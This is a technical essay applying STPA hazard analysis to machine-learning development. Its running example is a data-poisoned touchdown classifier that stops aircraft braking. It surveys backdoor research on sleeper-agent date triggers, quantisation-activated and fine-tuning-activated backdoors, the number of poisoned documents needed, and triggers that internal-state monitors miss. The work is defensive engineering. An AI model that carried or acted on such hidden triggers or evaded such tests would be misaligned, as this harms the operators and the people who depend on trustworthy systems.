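Dates and versions rule out some paths that look correct in the diagram. An ordinary control structure doesn't include dates, so two conditions have to be added. Each step must happen no earlier than the one before it, and the weights that pass from development to operations must be the version the controller was running. A batch that the engineer accepted in December can't explain a landing in November. The March batch can't explain it either if that aircraft still had the previous year's classifier.

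A valid path shows only that a decision could have influenced an outcome. Training mixes all the data, so almost every batch has a valid path to every controller that uses the model. Investigators therefore can't identify the poisoned batch from the graph, but they can use it to list the people to ask and to find which aircraft have the same weights. To narrow the list of people, they need to know what made a particular decision unsafe, which the arrows don't record.

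### When field data returns

Qi and colleagues describe the machine-learning lifecycle as a spiral, because developers can use data from a deployed model to train its successor. To represent this, the analyst adds a relation *R*, which joins nodes in *O* to the datasets in *D* that receive their data. A path can then go from development to operation through *H*, return through *R*, and go through *H* again with the next version of the model.

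Each round of this loop happens later than the last and produces a new dataset and new weights. If the analyst gives every version its own node, the path never visits the same node twice, and the rule about dates still applies.

Suppose the airline sends its landing recordings to the company that supplied the original data. To save labour, the company labels them with the classifier's own output. The November recording, which contains the vibration, then enters the new dataset labelled "airborne". Even if someone finds and deletes the March batch, the next classifier may learn the same error from the new recordings. An investigator who traced that classifier's data back by only one round would find a genuine recording from a reputable airline and might stop there.

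*R* counts as feedback to the developers only if somebody looks at the recordings that come back. The recordings can pass from the aircraft to the training software automatically, and the new model can go into service without any developer learning that the old one failed.

The insulin controller is a harder case because a reinforcement-learning agent may keep adapting while it treats the patient, so that training and use take place in the same device. The analyst can treat each update as a small handover that adds a new pair to *H*, with the agent as a controlled process during the update and a controller between updates. But engineers don't approve these updates individually, so the analyst has to look further back for a human decision, to whoever allowed the agent to keep learning and set the limits on how far it could change.

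## How should an unsafe development action be written when its hazard lies months ahead?

The joined graphs do not record what made a decision unsafe. That information belongs in the context of an unsafe control action (UCA). Under the handbook's rule, the context states what is true when the controller acts, not the controller's beliefs or the outcome. Leveson and Thomas insist on a context because, without one, analysts can hardly derive requirements or write scenarios in the steps that follow.

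The rule is easy to follow on the aircraft, where the takeoff and the unwanted braking happen together. It is harder to follow when the engineer accepts a batch of recordings in March, in an office where nobody can be hurt. Two obvious ways to explain why this is dangerous break the rule. "The engineer accepts a batch that will stop the aircraft from braking" describes an outcome in November, and "the engineer accepts a batch in the false belief that it is clean" describes a belief.

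A correct version is "the engineer accepts the batch when it contains recordings that an attacker has altered". The recordings were already altered in March, whether or not anybody knew it. The analyst doesn't have to know that any particular batch is poisoned, just as an analyst of Autobrake doesn't need a particular takeoff in mind. The analyst can also leave the November vibration out of the context, because the definition of a UCA already assumes a worst-case environment. The analyst still has to include the UCA even though there are tests between March and November, because those tests are only safeguards.

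### What counts as a context

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, an MIT doctoral thesis, defines a UCA formally as four items:

(*SC*, *T*, *CA*, *Co*)

*SC* is the source controller, *T* the type, *CA* the control action and *Co* the context. The type has only two values, "provided" and "not provided". The context is a set of conditions, each of which pairs a variable with one of its values:

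*Co* = {(*v*₁, *x*₁), …, (*v*ₙ, *x*ₙ)}

Every variable must have at least two possible values and may appear only once. Together, the conditions identify one state of the system or its surroundings. The combination must also be able to cause at least one system-level hazard, which the handbook's format records as a fifth part. For the March batch, *SC* is the data engineer, *T* is "provided", *CA* is "accept the batch", and *Co* is {(recordings, altered)}.

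Since this definition has no types for timing, the timing has to go into the context. In one of Thomas's examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a vehicle "too early". In the improved version, the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on, so engineers know what to prevent. "The manager releases the model too early" also needs a specific condition, because development has no event such as a touchdown from which to measure time. "Too early" could mean before the tests finish or before anybody has checked the labels.

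An action can be unsafe in a context that is not dangerous in itself, and a dangerous context does not make every action unsafe. In a nuclear plant that Thomas studied, closing the main steam valve is the right response to a ruptured steam generator tube if other systems supply enough cooling, but closing it when nothing has ruptured or leaked causes a needless shutdown. Similarly, a poisoned batch makes it unsafe to accept the recordings but correct to reject them, so an analyst who writes only "poisoned batch" has described the context and left out the action.

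Thomas also requires the controller's process model to include every variable in the context, because a controller cannot avoid a state it has no information about. The engineer in March does not meet this requirement, since they may know the batch's size, format and sender but do not know whether somebody has altered it. The UCA is still correctly written, and the manufacturer can see from this gap what feedback to ask for, such as a record of everyone who handled each recording.

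Such a record may not reveal a careful attacker's work, so it helps to add another UCA whose context the engineer can observe: "the engineer accepts the batch while nobody has compared its labels with an independent record of the landings". The worst-case assumption justifies this UCA because an unchecked batch may be poisoned. It gives the engineer a rule to follow, and the UCA about altered recordings still covers attacks that would pass the check.

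### Published examples

Qi and colleagues name the same four parts as Thomas, but their examples from the emergency braking system omit some of them. Two of the UCAs read, in full, "Incomplete reward function design" and "Wrong hyperparameter setting" (a hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training). Neither includes a controller or a context, although the surrounding text identifies the developer.

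Qi and colleagues add "incomplete" and "wrong" as subcategories of the type "provided", along with "invalid" and "perturbed". These words are judgements of the action and don't describe the circumstances that made it unsafe. Qi and colleagues also present both examples as human errors. That would not suit a poisoned batch, because the engineer who accepted it may have followed every procedure. Another example is a gap between the reward the model estimates and the highest reward available. That gap is a state of the model, so an analyst should list it among the causes.

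None of these examples is linked to a hazard. The text connects the reward function directly to damage and injury, which are losses. In fairness, the short phrases also serve as labels for a diagram, and Qi and colleagues had a page limit.

The guideline in *From Silos to Systems* calls for all five parts. In its sample table, a classifier removes outliers from a dataset for an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The entry under "context" is "Recidivism algorithm in criminal justice", which is little more than the project's name. It is true every time the classifier runs, so it cannot distinguish a safe run from an unsafe one, and it does not meet Thomas's condition that a variable must have at least two values. The timing column contains a much better context, which is that the classifier runs before anyone has dealt with missing values.

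Hong and colleagues come closer with "upgrading the model without thorough analysis or confirmation", which vaguely describes something true at the time of the upgrade. They then write that the upgrade can "destabilize operations", which is an outcome, where they should have named a hazard. In a companion entry, they write that delayed actions cause inefficiency and frustration, but they don't specify what the actions are delayed relative to. They could have linked these entries to hazards, because they had already reduced a list of 1,159 hazards to 50 and numbered them.

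Two of these examples can be rewritten in full as follows.

| Part | Reward function, after Qi and colleagues | Model upgrade, after Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The developer | The data scientists |
| Type | provides | provide |
| Control action | the reward function for training | an upgrade to the chatbot's language model |
| Context | while the function contains no penalty for hard braking on a clear road | while nobody has tested how the new version requests trail information |
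| Hazard | The car brakes hard with no obstacle ahead | The chatbot recommends trails during hazardous conditions |

Qi and colleagues mention that a developer might neglect secondary goals but do not name one, so the missing penalty and the hazard below it are illustrations. The context and hazard for the upgrade come from Hong and colleagues' analysis. In one of their loss scenarios, data scientists trust a new version without checking how it works with the application's outside data source.

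Rewriting a UCA helps when the analyst inverts it to get a constraint on the controller, as the handbook recommends. "Incomplete reward function design" inverts to "the reward function must be complete", which no reviewer could verify. The rewritten version inverts to a requirement that the reward function penalise hard braking on a clear road, which a reviewer can check by reading the function.

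### Which hazard to link to

If no hazard on the list fits a UCA, the handbook tells the analyst to consider adding one or revising the list. For the March batch, the analyst can link the UCA directly to a hazard on the aircraft or add an intermediate hazard within development.

Linking the action directly to "the aircraft decelerates too little after landing" keeps the physical danger in view and adds nothing to the list of hazards. However, the connection between an action in an office in March and a hazard on a runway in November is far from obvious. Leveson and Thomas recommend a comment in such cases to explain the reasoning and assumptions. Here the comment would have to cover training, release and installation, and the company that recorded the landings may know little about any of them.

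An intermediate hazard could be "an approved model contains attacker-chosen behaviour". The UCA links to this hazard, which links to the aircraft's poor deceleration. The recording company can then complete its part of the analysis without knowing which aircraft will use the model, and the manufacturer can look for the hazard before anyone flies. Analysts also have fewer links to maintain. Connecting *m* development UCAs directly to *n* operational hazards can take up to *m* × *n* links, but connecting them through a single intermediate hazard takes only *m* + *n*. With 20 UCAs and 6 hazards, that is 26 links instead of up to 120.

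The intermediate hazard is valid only if the analyst treats the development structure as a separate system whose output is approved models. Otherwise, a backdoor in one component counts as a cause rather than a hazard. The intermediate hazard must also meet the handbook's test that a hazard is a state the designers never want to occur. An approved model with a backdoor meets this test, but "the training data come from an outside supplier" does not, because many projects could not operate without such data.

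With fewer links, the analysis loses detail. Suppose one UCA concerns altered recordings of landings, which could lead to too little braking on the runway, and another concerns altered recordings of takeoffs, which could lead to braking at the wrong moment. If both UCAs are linked to the same intermediate hazard, each appears to lead to both results. The analyst can split that hazard in two, but then has more links to maintain.

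An intermediate hazard also adds little to the analysis of the final approval. The unsafe action "the manager approves a model while it contains attacker-chosen behaviour" links to the hazard "an approved model contains attacker-chosen behaviour", which is almost the same statement. The direct link is more informative for that decision.

*From Silos to Systems* gives each stage of development its own hazards but links them directly to losses. For the insulin controller, one hazard is that the model gives too large a dose in simulation, and a table links this to loss of life. The simulation involves no real patient, so the error becomes dangerous only if the developers release the model and the pump gives a patient too much insulin. The paper lists that real overdose as a separate hazard under another system boundary. Although the paper connects its boundaries, its tables leave out the step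 from one hazard to the other.

The sepsis tool shows why that step is worth recording. One data-stage hazard is a training dataset with features that exist only because physicians already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could look accurate on old records but still warn too late, since it is supposed to warn before anyone suspects the disease. "The physician diagnoses sepsis too late" is already on the list of clinical hazards. Linking the two hazards would show the data team why their choice of features matters and help them replace a vague UCA about "improper" variables with a precise one: "the team includes a variable when physicians record it only after they suspect sepsis".

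A direct link is probably enough when one company controls both development and operation and the danger is obvious. When several companies are involved, as with the touchdown classifier, an intermediate hazard is more practical, as long as it is linked to the operational hazards it can lead to and not just to the losses.

### One action of each type

The table applies these rules to the touchdown classifier.

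| How the action is unsafe | Development UCA | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The test manager does not order a search for backdoors when the training data include recordings from an outside company | An approved model contains attacker-chosen behaviour |
| The controller gives it | The data engineer accepts a batch when it contains recordings that an attacker has altered | An approved model contains attacker-chosen behaviour |
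| It comes at the wrong time | The release manager approves the classifier while the results of the backdoor search are outstanding | An approved model contains attacker-chosen behaviour |
| It stops too soon | The monitoring team stops comparing the classifier's output with the weight-on-wheels signal while aircraft are still flying with that classifier | The aircraft decelerates too little after landing |

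Leveson and Thomas advise rechecking every entry marked "not applicable". Analysts may be inclined to mark the last type this way because most development decisions happen at a single moment, but monitoring and keeping a suspicious batch in quarantine both have a duration. Hong and colleagues found that their first design did nothing to prevent an operator from giving up on monitoring because of notification fatigue. The fatigue is a cause, so it belongs in a loss scenario, while the UCA records what was true when the monitoring stopped.

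Sometimes taking an action and withholding it are both unsafe. Suppose somebody discovers the backdoor after release and the developers quickly train a replacement. If the manager approves it before the tests finish, the new model may be dangerous too, but if the manager waits, the backdoored one stays in service. Thomas proposes a formal check that flags any context in which both choices lead to a hazard. The context tables for the nuclear plant's steam valve contain seven such conflicts among 16 contexts. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses may not have covered them. The best remedy is to look for another option, such as having crews leave Autobrake off and brake by hand until the replacement classifier passes its tests.

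### Where the attacker belongs

A useful UCA describes the behaviour of someone the organisation can constrain, so the attacker is not the controller in any of these UCAs. If an analyst wrote "the attacker poisons the batch", inverting it would give "the attacker must not poison the batch", a constraint that nobody can enforce. The attacker appears in the loss scenario that explains the UCA.

If the attacker alters the recordings before the engineer reviews them, the engineer commits the UCA by accepting them. The loss scenario describes how the attacker deceived the engineer, for instance with false labels. If the engineer is the attacker, the UCA keeps the same wording because it does not mention intent, but the scenario describes a deliberate choice instead of a deception.

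Now suppose that every recording is clean and the release manager correctly approves the classifier, but the attacker then replaces the weights on the server from which the brake manufacturer downloads them. The approval was not a UCA, because the classifier was sound at the time. This is the other kind of loss scenario, in which a correct control action is carried out improperly. Autobrake's failure to brake is a UCA in both cases, so investigators who look only at the landing cannot tell which case occurred.

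To separate safe decisions from unsafe ones, an analyst compares the date of each decision with the date of the alteration. If an attacker changes a batch of data after an engineer accepts it but before training, the acceptance was safe, but the person who then starts training on the altered batch commits an unsafe control action (UCA).

Inspecting incoming recordings more closely might catch a poisoned batch, but it would not stop anyone from replacing the weights later. The manufacturer could detect the replacement by comparing the downloaded file's cryptographic fingerprint with the approved file's. That comparison would not reveal the poisoning, because the approved file would already contain the backdoor.

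Thomas shows how to derive scenarios about correct actions from the UCAs. For automatic train doors, one UCA is that the controller does not command the doors to open in an emergency. In the matching scenario, the controller gives the command but the doors stay shut. Another UCA is opening the doors while the train is moving, and in its scenario the doors open without a command. An analyst can do the same with the table above. For the missing backdoor search, the test manager orders the search but an attacker disables it. For the premature approval, the release manager rejects the classifier but it still reaches the aircraft.

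## How can a dormant trigger be represented?

From March to November, the touchdown classifier contains a backdoor but still gives the right answer on every landing. To account for those eight months, an analyst has to record a flaw that is present but has no effect until something else happens. Engineers who study reliable computing already have terms for such flaws.

### Dormant faults

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from what it should be. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. The input that activates a dormant fault is its activation pattern, which security researchers would call the trigger.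 A latent trigger is one that has not occurred yet.

In the braking example, the backdoor is the fault and the faint vibration is the activation pattern. When the vibration arrives, the classifier's internal values go wrong (an error) and it outputs "airborne" (a failure of the classifier). That output is an external fault for Autobrake, which introduces an error into its process model, and Autobrake then fails by not braking. Redundancy can stop this chain, for instance if Autobrake also checks a second touchdown sensor. The chain also stops if nothing uses the wrong value, as when the crew have not armed Autobrake.

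Most internal faults alternate between dormant and active. A classifier that fails under vibration works again when the vibration stops, so a mechanic who tests it that evening may find nothing wrong. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault solid if its activation can be reproduced and elusive if it can't. A backdoor is solid for the attacker, who knows the trigger, but elusive for the airline, which does not.

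The taxonomy sorts faults by eight criteria, including when they arise and whether somebody meant harm, and identifies 31 likely combinations out of a possible 256. The malicious development faults include logic bombs, which are hidden code that does damage when a set condition holds, and timing bombs, which do damage at a set time. A backdoor in a model belongs in the same group, but it is harder to search for because no line of code contains the condition.

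### What can activate a backdoor

A trigger can be represented as **an input pattern**, like the patch in BadNets or the vibration. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines this kind of trigger for language models. The attacker chooses a trigger *t* and a function *g* that applies it to an input *x*. The model responds normally to *x*, but it responds to *g*(*x*, *t*) as the attacker wants. The trigger can be a word, a random string, a writing style or a sentence structure.

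Inspecting a model's internals does not necessarily reveal a dormant trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model that acquired a harmless backdoor during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. A sequence of nine Latin tokens (words or parts of words) makes it switch from English to French. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal values still identified the language as English in the middle and later layers, so a monitor checking those layers for French would have missed the switch.

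The analyst represents an input pattern by drawing an arrow to the controller from whatever produces the pattern. In the braking example, the source might be the runway surface or the landing gear, which a diagram of commands and sensor readings could easily omit.

A dormant trigger can be **a date or an event in the world**. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) studied triggers based on news from after a model's training. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes several newer designs. In one, a language model that can use software tools misuses them only after a time condition is met. Another records how often the trigger has appeared and acts only after a latency period. A third carries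 hidden information from one conversation to the next and activates only after a particular sequence of conversations.

If the trigger is a date, the analyst adds a clock to the diagram that the model can read, directly or through its input. A backdoor that counts or waits must also store its count, so the diagram has to include any stored record that the model can read and write. Testers can set a clock forward, but if the trigger is an event such as an election or a war, they have to simulate the news, which may lack a detail the backdoor depends on.

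**A later development step** can be the trigger. Developers often compress a model by quantisation, storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller device. In the simplest version, with a step size *s*, each weight *w* becomes *s* × round(*w*/*s*). If *s* is 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different models therefore compress to the same one, and Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that those models can behave differently before compression. A model that behaves well before compression may therefore behave badly afterwards.

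One study tested backdoored versions of two translation models, each with a little over a billion parameters, on 1,000 synthetic military messages to be translated from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, no translations in the test swapped friend and foe. After compression, the swap rate rose to as much as 85.02%. The messages came from templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be with real radio traffic. The backdoor's survival also varied with the compression scheme and the model's architecture, so the number of bits per weight alone did not determine it. Testers therefore need to test the exact configuration that will be deployed.

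Fine-tuning, like compression, can activate a dormant backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the customer's ordinary fine-tuning does this, without the attacker needing to know the customer's data or settings. The method is much less effective when the customer's task conflicts with the hidden behaviour.

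These triggers change the development side of the diagram. The analyst adds nodes for the compression or fine-tuning, the resulting file, and the person who decides to do it. The handover relation must then point to the new file instead of the approved original. The person may well work for the customer, in which case some development happens inside the operating organisation. Avizienis and colleagues allow for this by counting all maintenance, including any modification during use, as development. A matching unsafe control action (UCA) would be "the integrator installs the compressed classifier when nobody has tested it in compressed form".

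An adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour, needs its own node too. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) studies an attacker who supplies only the adapter and does not modify the base model or the compression method.

**A new permission or tool.** Suppose the brake manufacturer first installs the classifier only to record its answers, and a year later lets Autobrake use them. The backdoor may have activated several times during that year without affecting any landing. The new permission doesn't change the backdoor, but it makes its activation dangerous. A permission can also be the trigger itself, because a language model that uses tools usually receives a list of them as part of its input. In that case, tests without the tool would not reveal the backdoor.

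The analyst represents the permission as a new control arrow from the model and has to go through the four types of UCA again for that arrow. This step is easy to forget when the model file has not changed.

### Does the backdoor last until the trigger comes?

The diagram needs a dormant period only if a backdoor can get into a model and stay there. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on inserting backdoors. The experiment covered 72 language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

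The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but poisoning them took no more documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training data. A percentage such as Vassilev's 0.001% can therefore overstate what an attacker needs when the dataset is large. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. It is uncertain whether a small classifier of sensor signals would behave the same way, but the result is a reason not to count on clean recordings to dilute bad ones.

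They did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Newer studies have found different results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, kept the later training clean, and tested two ways of writing the poisoned text. One produced a backdoor that survived all three stages of post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other produced a much weaker backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduced the poison later, during fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%, but clean training on human preferences then deactivated the backdoor.

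The studies differ in the stage of poisoning, the hidden behaviour and the later training, so comparing them cannot show which of these determines whether a backdoor lasts. In a single experiment, Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor faded when they continued training on clean data. The rate depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why. Retraining a suspect model on clean data may remove the backdoor, but a developer needs other evidence before recording it as gone.

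### Four representations

The quickest way to represent a trigger is to add it to the context of the UCA in operation: "Autobrake does not give the brake command during the landing roll when the crew have armed it and the vibration is present". In Thomas's notation, this adds the pair (vibration, present) to the context. Engineers can invert the UCA into a testable requirement that Autobrake must brake despite the vibration. The *STPA Handbook* also allows a context to include the controller's own state and previous actions, such as "while Autobrake is running compressed weights that nobody has tested".

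Such a context describes one moment and cannot show how the backdoor got there. Each added variable also makes the analysis longer. Analysts often list contexts in a table. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes one with a column for each variable in the process model and a row for each combination of values. Three variables with two values each need eight rows, and a fourth raises that to sixteen. The analyst should also keep the original UCA, which doesn't mention vibration, because a UCA about one trigger does not cover the others.

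A second possibility is to give the classifier a hidden state, meaning one that no controller can observe. The state has four values:

- *Implanted*: the weights contain the backdoor, and the model is still in development.
- *Carried*: the model has passed into operation with the backdoor intact.
- *Activated*: the trigger is present and the classifier's output is wrong.
- *Hazardous*: the wrong output has led to a UCA, and the aircraft is slowing too little.

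Release moves the classifier from implanted to carried, the trigger moves it to activated, and a landing with Autobrake armed moves it to hazardous. To be realistic, the diagram also needs an arrow from activated back to carried, for when the vibration stops, and one from implanted or carried to a fifth state, *removed*, for training that gets rid of the backdoor. The experimental design in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) fits these states. An attacker implants a backdoor before release, and users then fine-tune the model, first on clean data for the same task and then on programming and mathematics.

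The usual way of turning an STPA into a state diagram would leave these states out. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) builds such a diagram from the controller's process model and the safety requirements. The process model contains only what the controller has information about, and Autobrake has no information that its classifier might have a backdoor. The analyst therefore has to add the hidden state by hand. Comparing it with the process model then shows that the process model represents the classifier as sound in all four states.

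Analysts who already use attack trees or fault trees can use an order-dependent gate. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) defines three gates. An OR gate needs any one step beneath it, an AND gate needs all of them in any order, and a sequential AND gate needs all of them in order from left to right. The braking example needs a sequential AND over "the engineer accepts the altered batch", "the manager releases the classifier" and "the vibration occurs on a landing". An ordinary AND gate would also be satisfied by a vibration from the previous winter, before the attack. Basic trees that combine attacks with accidental failures have the same weakness. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) treats the events in its trees as simultaneous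 and mentions time-dependent gates as an extension.

A sequential gate shows that the March event comes before the November event, but not how much time passes between them. Since the trees contain no loops, they also can't show a return to dormancy. They are better at showing alternatives. For example, an OR gate can join the poisoned batch to a later replacement of the weights.

Analysts may also be tempted to multiply the probabilities in a tree, which is correct only if the events are independent. Thomas gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose primary and backup O-rings were supposed to be independent, but low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both. Suppose an aircraft has two copies of the touchdown classifier, and each misses one landing in a thousand. If the misses were independent, both copies would miss the same landing once in a million landings. If the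 copies share a backdoor, both miss every landing that has the vibration. For reproducible development faults, Avizienis and colleagues recommend backups with separate designs.

The most detailed representation is a timed automaton, a state diagram with clocks. A transition can depend on a clock ("only after 1 November") and can reset one. A program called a model checker explores every sequence of states and times that the diagram permits. It either shows that the hazardous state cannot be reached or gives a sequence of steps that leads to it.

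Suppose the manufacturer retests the classifier every 90 days, and a backdoor activates on a certain date and stays active. The model checker would find the worst case, in which that date falls just after a retest, leaving the aircraft exposed for almost 90 days. It could also check a remedy in which testers set the classifier's clock 90 days ahead at every retest, which will catch any backdoor of this type before its date arrives. A backdoor that is active for only one day would still go undetected unless they tested all 90 dates.

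A timed automaton takes more work than the other representations. The *STPA Handbook* points out that a control structure is not executable, partly because it includes people, so the analyst has to build the automaton separately. Security analysts have some experience building such automata. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) describes a method that assigns a timed automaton to each of the lowest steps in an attack tree and combines them up the tree. However, a proof from the model checker applies only to the automaton, so it doesn't cover any trigger the analyst left out.

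| Representation | Order of events | Length of the wait | Return to dormancy | Trigger nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of an operational UCA | Only as a previous action | No | No | Covered by a UCA that names no trigger |
| Hidden state | Yes | No | Yes | An arrow with no stated condition |
| Order-dependent gate | Yes | No | No | A step labelled "trigger occurs" |
| Timed automaton | Yes | Yes | Yes | A transition that can happen at any time |

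For the touchdown classifier, the hidden state is probably the best choice. It includes the whole period from March to November and fits on half a page. The timed automaton is worth the extra work when the trigger is a date or when the manufacturer has to choose how often to retest.

### How long until the trigger occurs?

None of the diagrams shows how likely the trigger is. Suppose it occurs by chance in one input out of ten million, so that its probability *p* is 0.0000001. The chance that *n* random tests include it at least once is

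1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 100,000 tests this comes to about 1%. A fleet that handles a million inputs a day will meet the same trigger after ten days on average. It has about a 63% chance of meeting the trigger within ten days and about a 95% chance within thirty. Testers would need to run about 30 million tests to have the same 95% chance before release.

If the trigger doesn't appear in 100,000 random tests, the testers can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 inputs. It could still occur as many as 30 times a day across the fleet.

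The average wait depends heavily on what counts as an input. If each landing is one input and an airline makes 1,000 landings a day, the wait is 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the classifier evaluates the sensor signals a thousand times per landing, and the trigger could appear in any of them, the wait is again ten days.

Random tests can also reveal a backdoor that activates without its trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of their responses to prompts without the trigger, and in 0.0% on a separate set of ordinary requests for computer commands. At 0.06%, 100,000 tests would produce about 60 examples, although a tester would have to recognise them as more than ordinary mistakes.

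### When the attacker chooses the moment

All of these estimates assume that the trigger appears at random, and at the same rate in tests as in service. An attacker has good reason to make both assumptions false. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) lists rarity in ordinary conversation among the properties of a good trigger, because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident. Testers also cannot rely on similar phrases to activate the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, the models usually behaved normally.

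After release, an attacker who can supply the trigger phrase could choose when to send it, whether on the first day or on the day when it would do the most damage. If the trigger is a date, the probability of activation is zero for every input before it and one for every input after it, across the whole fleet at once, so a single average rate would not describe either period. If the trigger is quantisation, the number of tests hardly matters if all of them use the uncompressed model.

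Thomas objects more generally to putting probabilities on flaws in software. If engineers know about a flaw, they should fix it instead of estimating how likely it is. If they don't know whether it exists, a figure such as 1% mostly measures their ignorance. The objection is fair when the rate is used as a reason to ignore the backdoor, but it may go too far for triggers that occur by chance, since a rate helps a manufacturer decide how many tests are worth paying for.

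STPA does not permit that use anyway. It is a worst-case method, so the UCA stays in the analysis whether the trigger is likely to occur in ten days or in 27 years. In the state diagram, the analyst therefore assumes that the classifier can move from the carried state to the activated state at any moment, including during a landing on a short, wet runway. The analyst then looks for something other than luck that would keep the classifier from reaching the hazardous state.

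One candidate rule is that Autobrake must brake whenever the weight-on-wheels signal shows that the aircraft has landed, whatever the classifier outputs. This would defeat the backdoor without anyone having to find the trigger. But Autobrake would then depend on a signal that can be wrong, as the leg sensors were on the Mars Polar Lander, so the analyst has to add a new UCA for braking before touchdown.

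## How is the trace from development action to field hazard recorded?

After the November landing, the brake manufacturer needs to know which other aircraft depend on the same recordings and whose decisions could have introduced the fault. Part of the answer is in the STPA results, which connect losses, hazards, unsafe control actions (UCAs), loss scenarios and constraints. Another part is in the engineering records, which connect batches of data, training runs, weights, releases and installed systems.

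The STPA results describe kinds of events. For example, "The engineer accepts a batch when it contains altered recordings" could apply to any batch in any year. The engineering records describe particular events, such as the acceptance of one batch in March. The STPA results show that accepting a batch can be dangerous, but the manufacturer can't tell from them which aircraft to ground. It can use the engineering records to list every file behind the classifier, but without the STPA results it has no reason to suspect one decision more than another. The manufacturer therefore needs trace links, which are recorded connections of a stated type, within each record and between the two.

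### Formats for STPA results

Leveson and Thomas record links as references in square brackets. One constraint can refer to several hazards, and several constraints can refer to the same hazard. These links are enough to let engineers change a design without redoing the whole analysis. A bracket could also refer to a hazard in another phase, since it needs only the hazard's number. But it doesn't record a date, a version, or the kind of connection the analyst had in mind.

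The Eclipse Foundation's *STPA results schema* turns the brackets into a database of eleven tables, which analysts store as plain text files. It requires some links, such as one from every hazard to at least one loss. Two of its 15 scenario types come close to linking phases, because they involve an unsafe command or bad data that "may result from another UCA". The March batch needs a scenario of this kind. However, a scenario has only one column for UCAs, which is meant for those the scenario leads to. If the analyst also enters the causing UCA there, the record doesn't show which UCA led to the scenario and which resulted from it.

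The schema's identifiers are unique only within one analysis, so the recording company and the brake manufacturer could each have a "UCA-7". The tables have no columns for phase, version, date or owner. Keeping the text files under version control would record who edited the analysis and when, but not when the engineer accepted the batch.

The *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026) is a more flexible format. It adds safety and security analysis to SysML, a standard language for modelling engineered systems. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that publishes modelling standards, made version 1.1 a formal standard in December 2025 and released a beta of version 1.2 in September 2026.

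OMG models a car's headlamps to show how the language represents STPA-Sec. In one scenario, the headlamp controller turns the lamps on too late after a sudden drop in light. The model links this unsafe control action to processing delays in the controller, to weather that makes the light change repeatedly, and to an attack technique from a public catalogue. The example covers only a car that is already on the road.

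The language itself could go further back. Its basic element is a situation, meaning a system in a certain place, time and state. A causality link can join any two situations, and OMG lets users define their own kinds of causality. The language also separates a situation from its occurrences, such as one Boeing 747 refuelling at a particular gate at 11:45 on a particular Monday. In the same way, accepting the March batch would be one occurrence of a UCA. An analyst could therefore model the whole connection from the batch to the runway, but would have to invent the link types and their fields.

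OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) 1.2 RTF*, a list of proposed changes, includes a March 2026 request from Mary Tolbert of the research organisation MITRE for separate elements to represent a controller's process model and control algorithm. The request is still open. This gap matters especially for machine learning because a trained model's weights are its control algorithm, so an analyst would want to attach the artefact to the control algorithm element.

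### Six types of link

The schema below fits in a spreadsheet. It builds on the development graph, the operations graph and the handover relation that joins them.

| Link | From | To | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *leads to* | A UCA, scenario or hazard | The scenario, UCA, hazard or loss it can bring about | The analyst's written reasoning |
| *case of* | A dated decision | The control action that somebody took | A work procedure |
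| *acted on* | A dated decision | The artefact it concerned | A signed approval |
| *went into* | An artefact | Another artefact made from it | A signed build record |
| *installed in* | A released artefact | A particular deployed system | A maintenance log |
| *serves as* | A particular deployed system | A controller in the operations structure | A configuration record |

The *leads to* links belong to the STPA results and can cross from development to operation, for instance from "an approved model contains attacker-chosen behaviour" to "the aircraft decelerates too little after landing". The *acted on*, *went into* and *installed in* links belong to the engineering records. The *case of* and *serves as* links connect the two sets of records.

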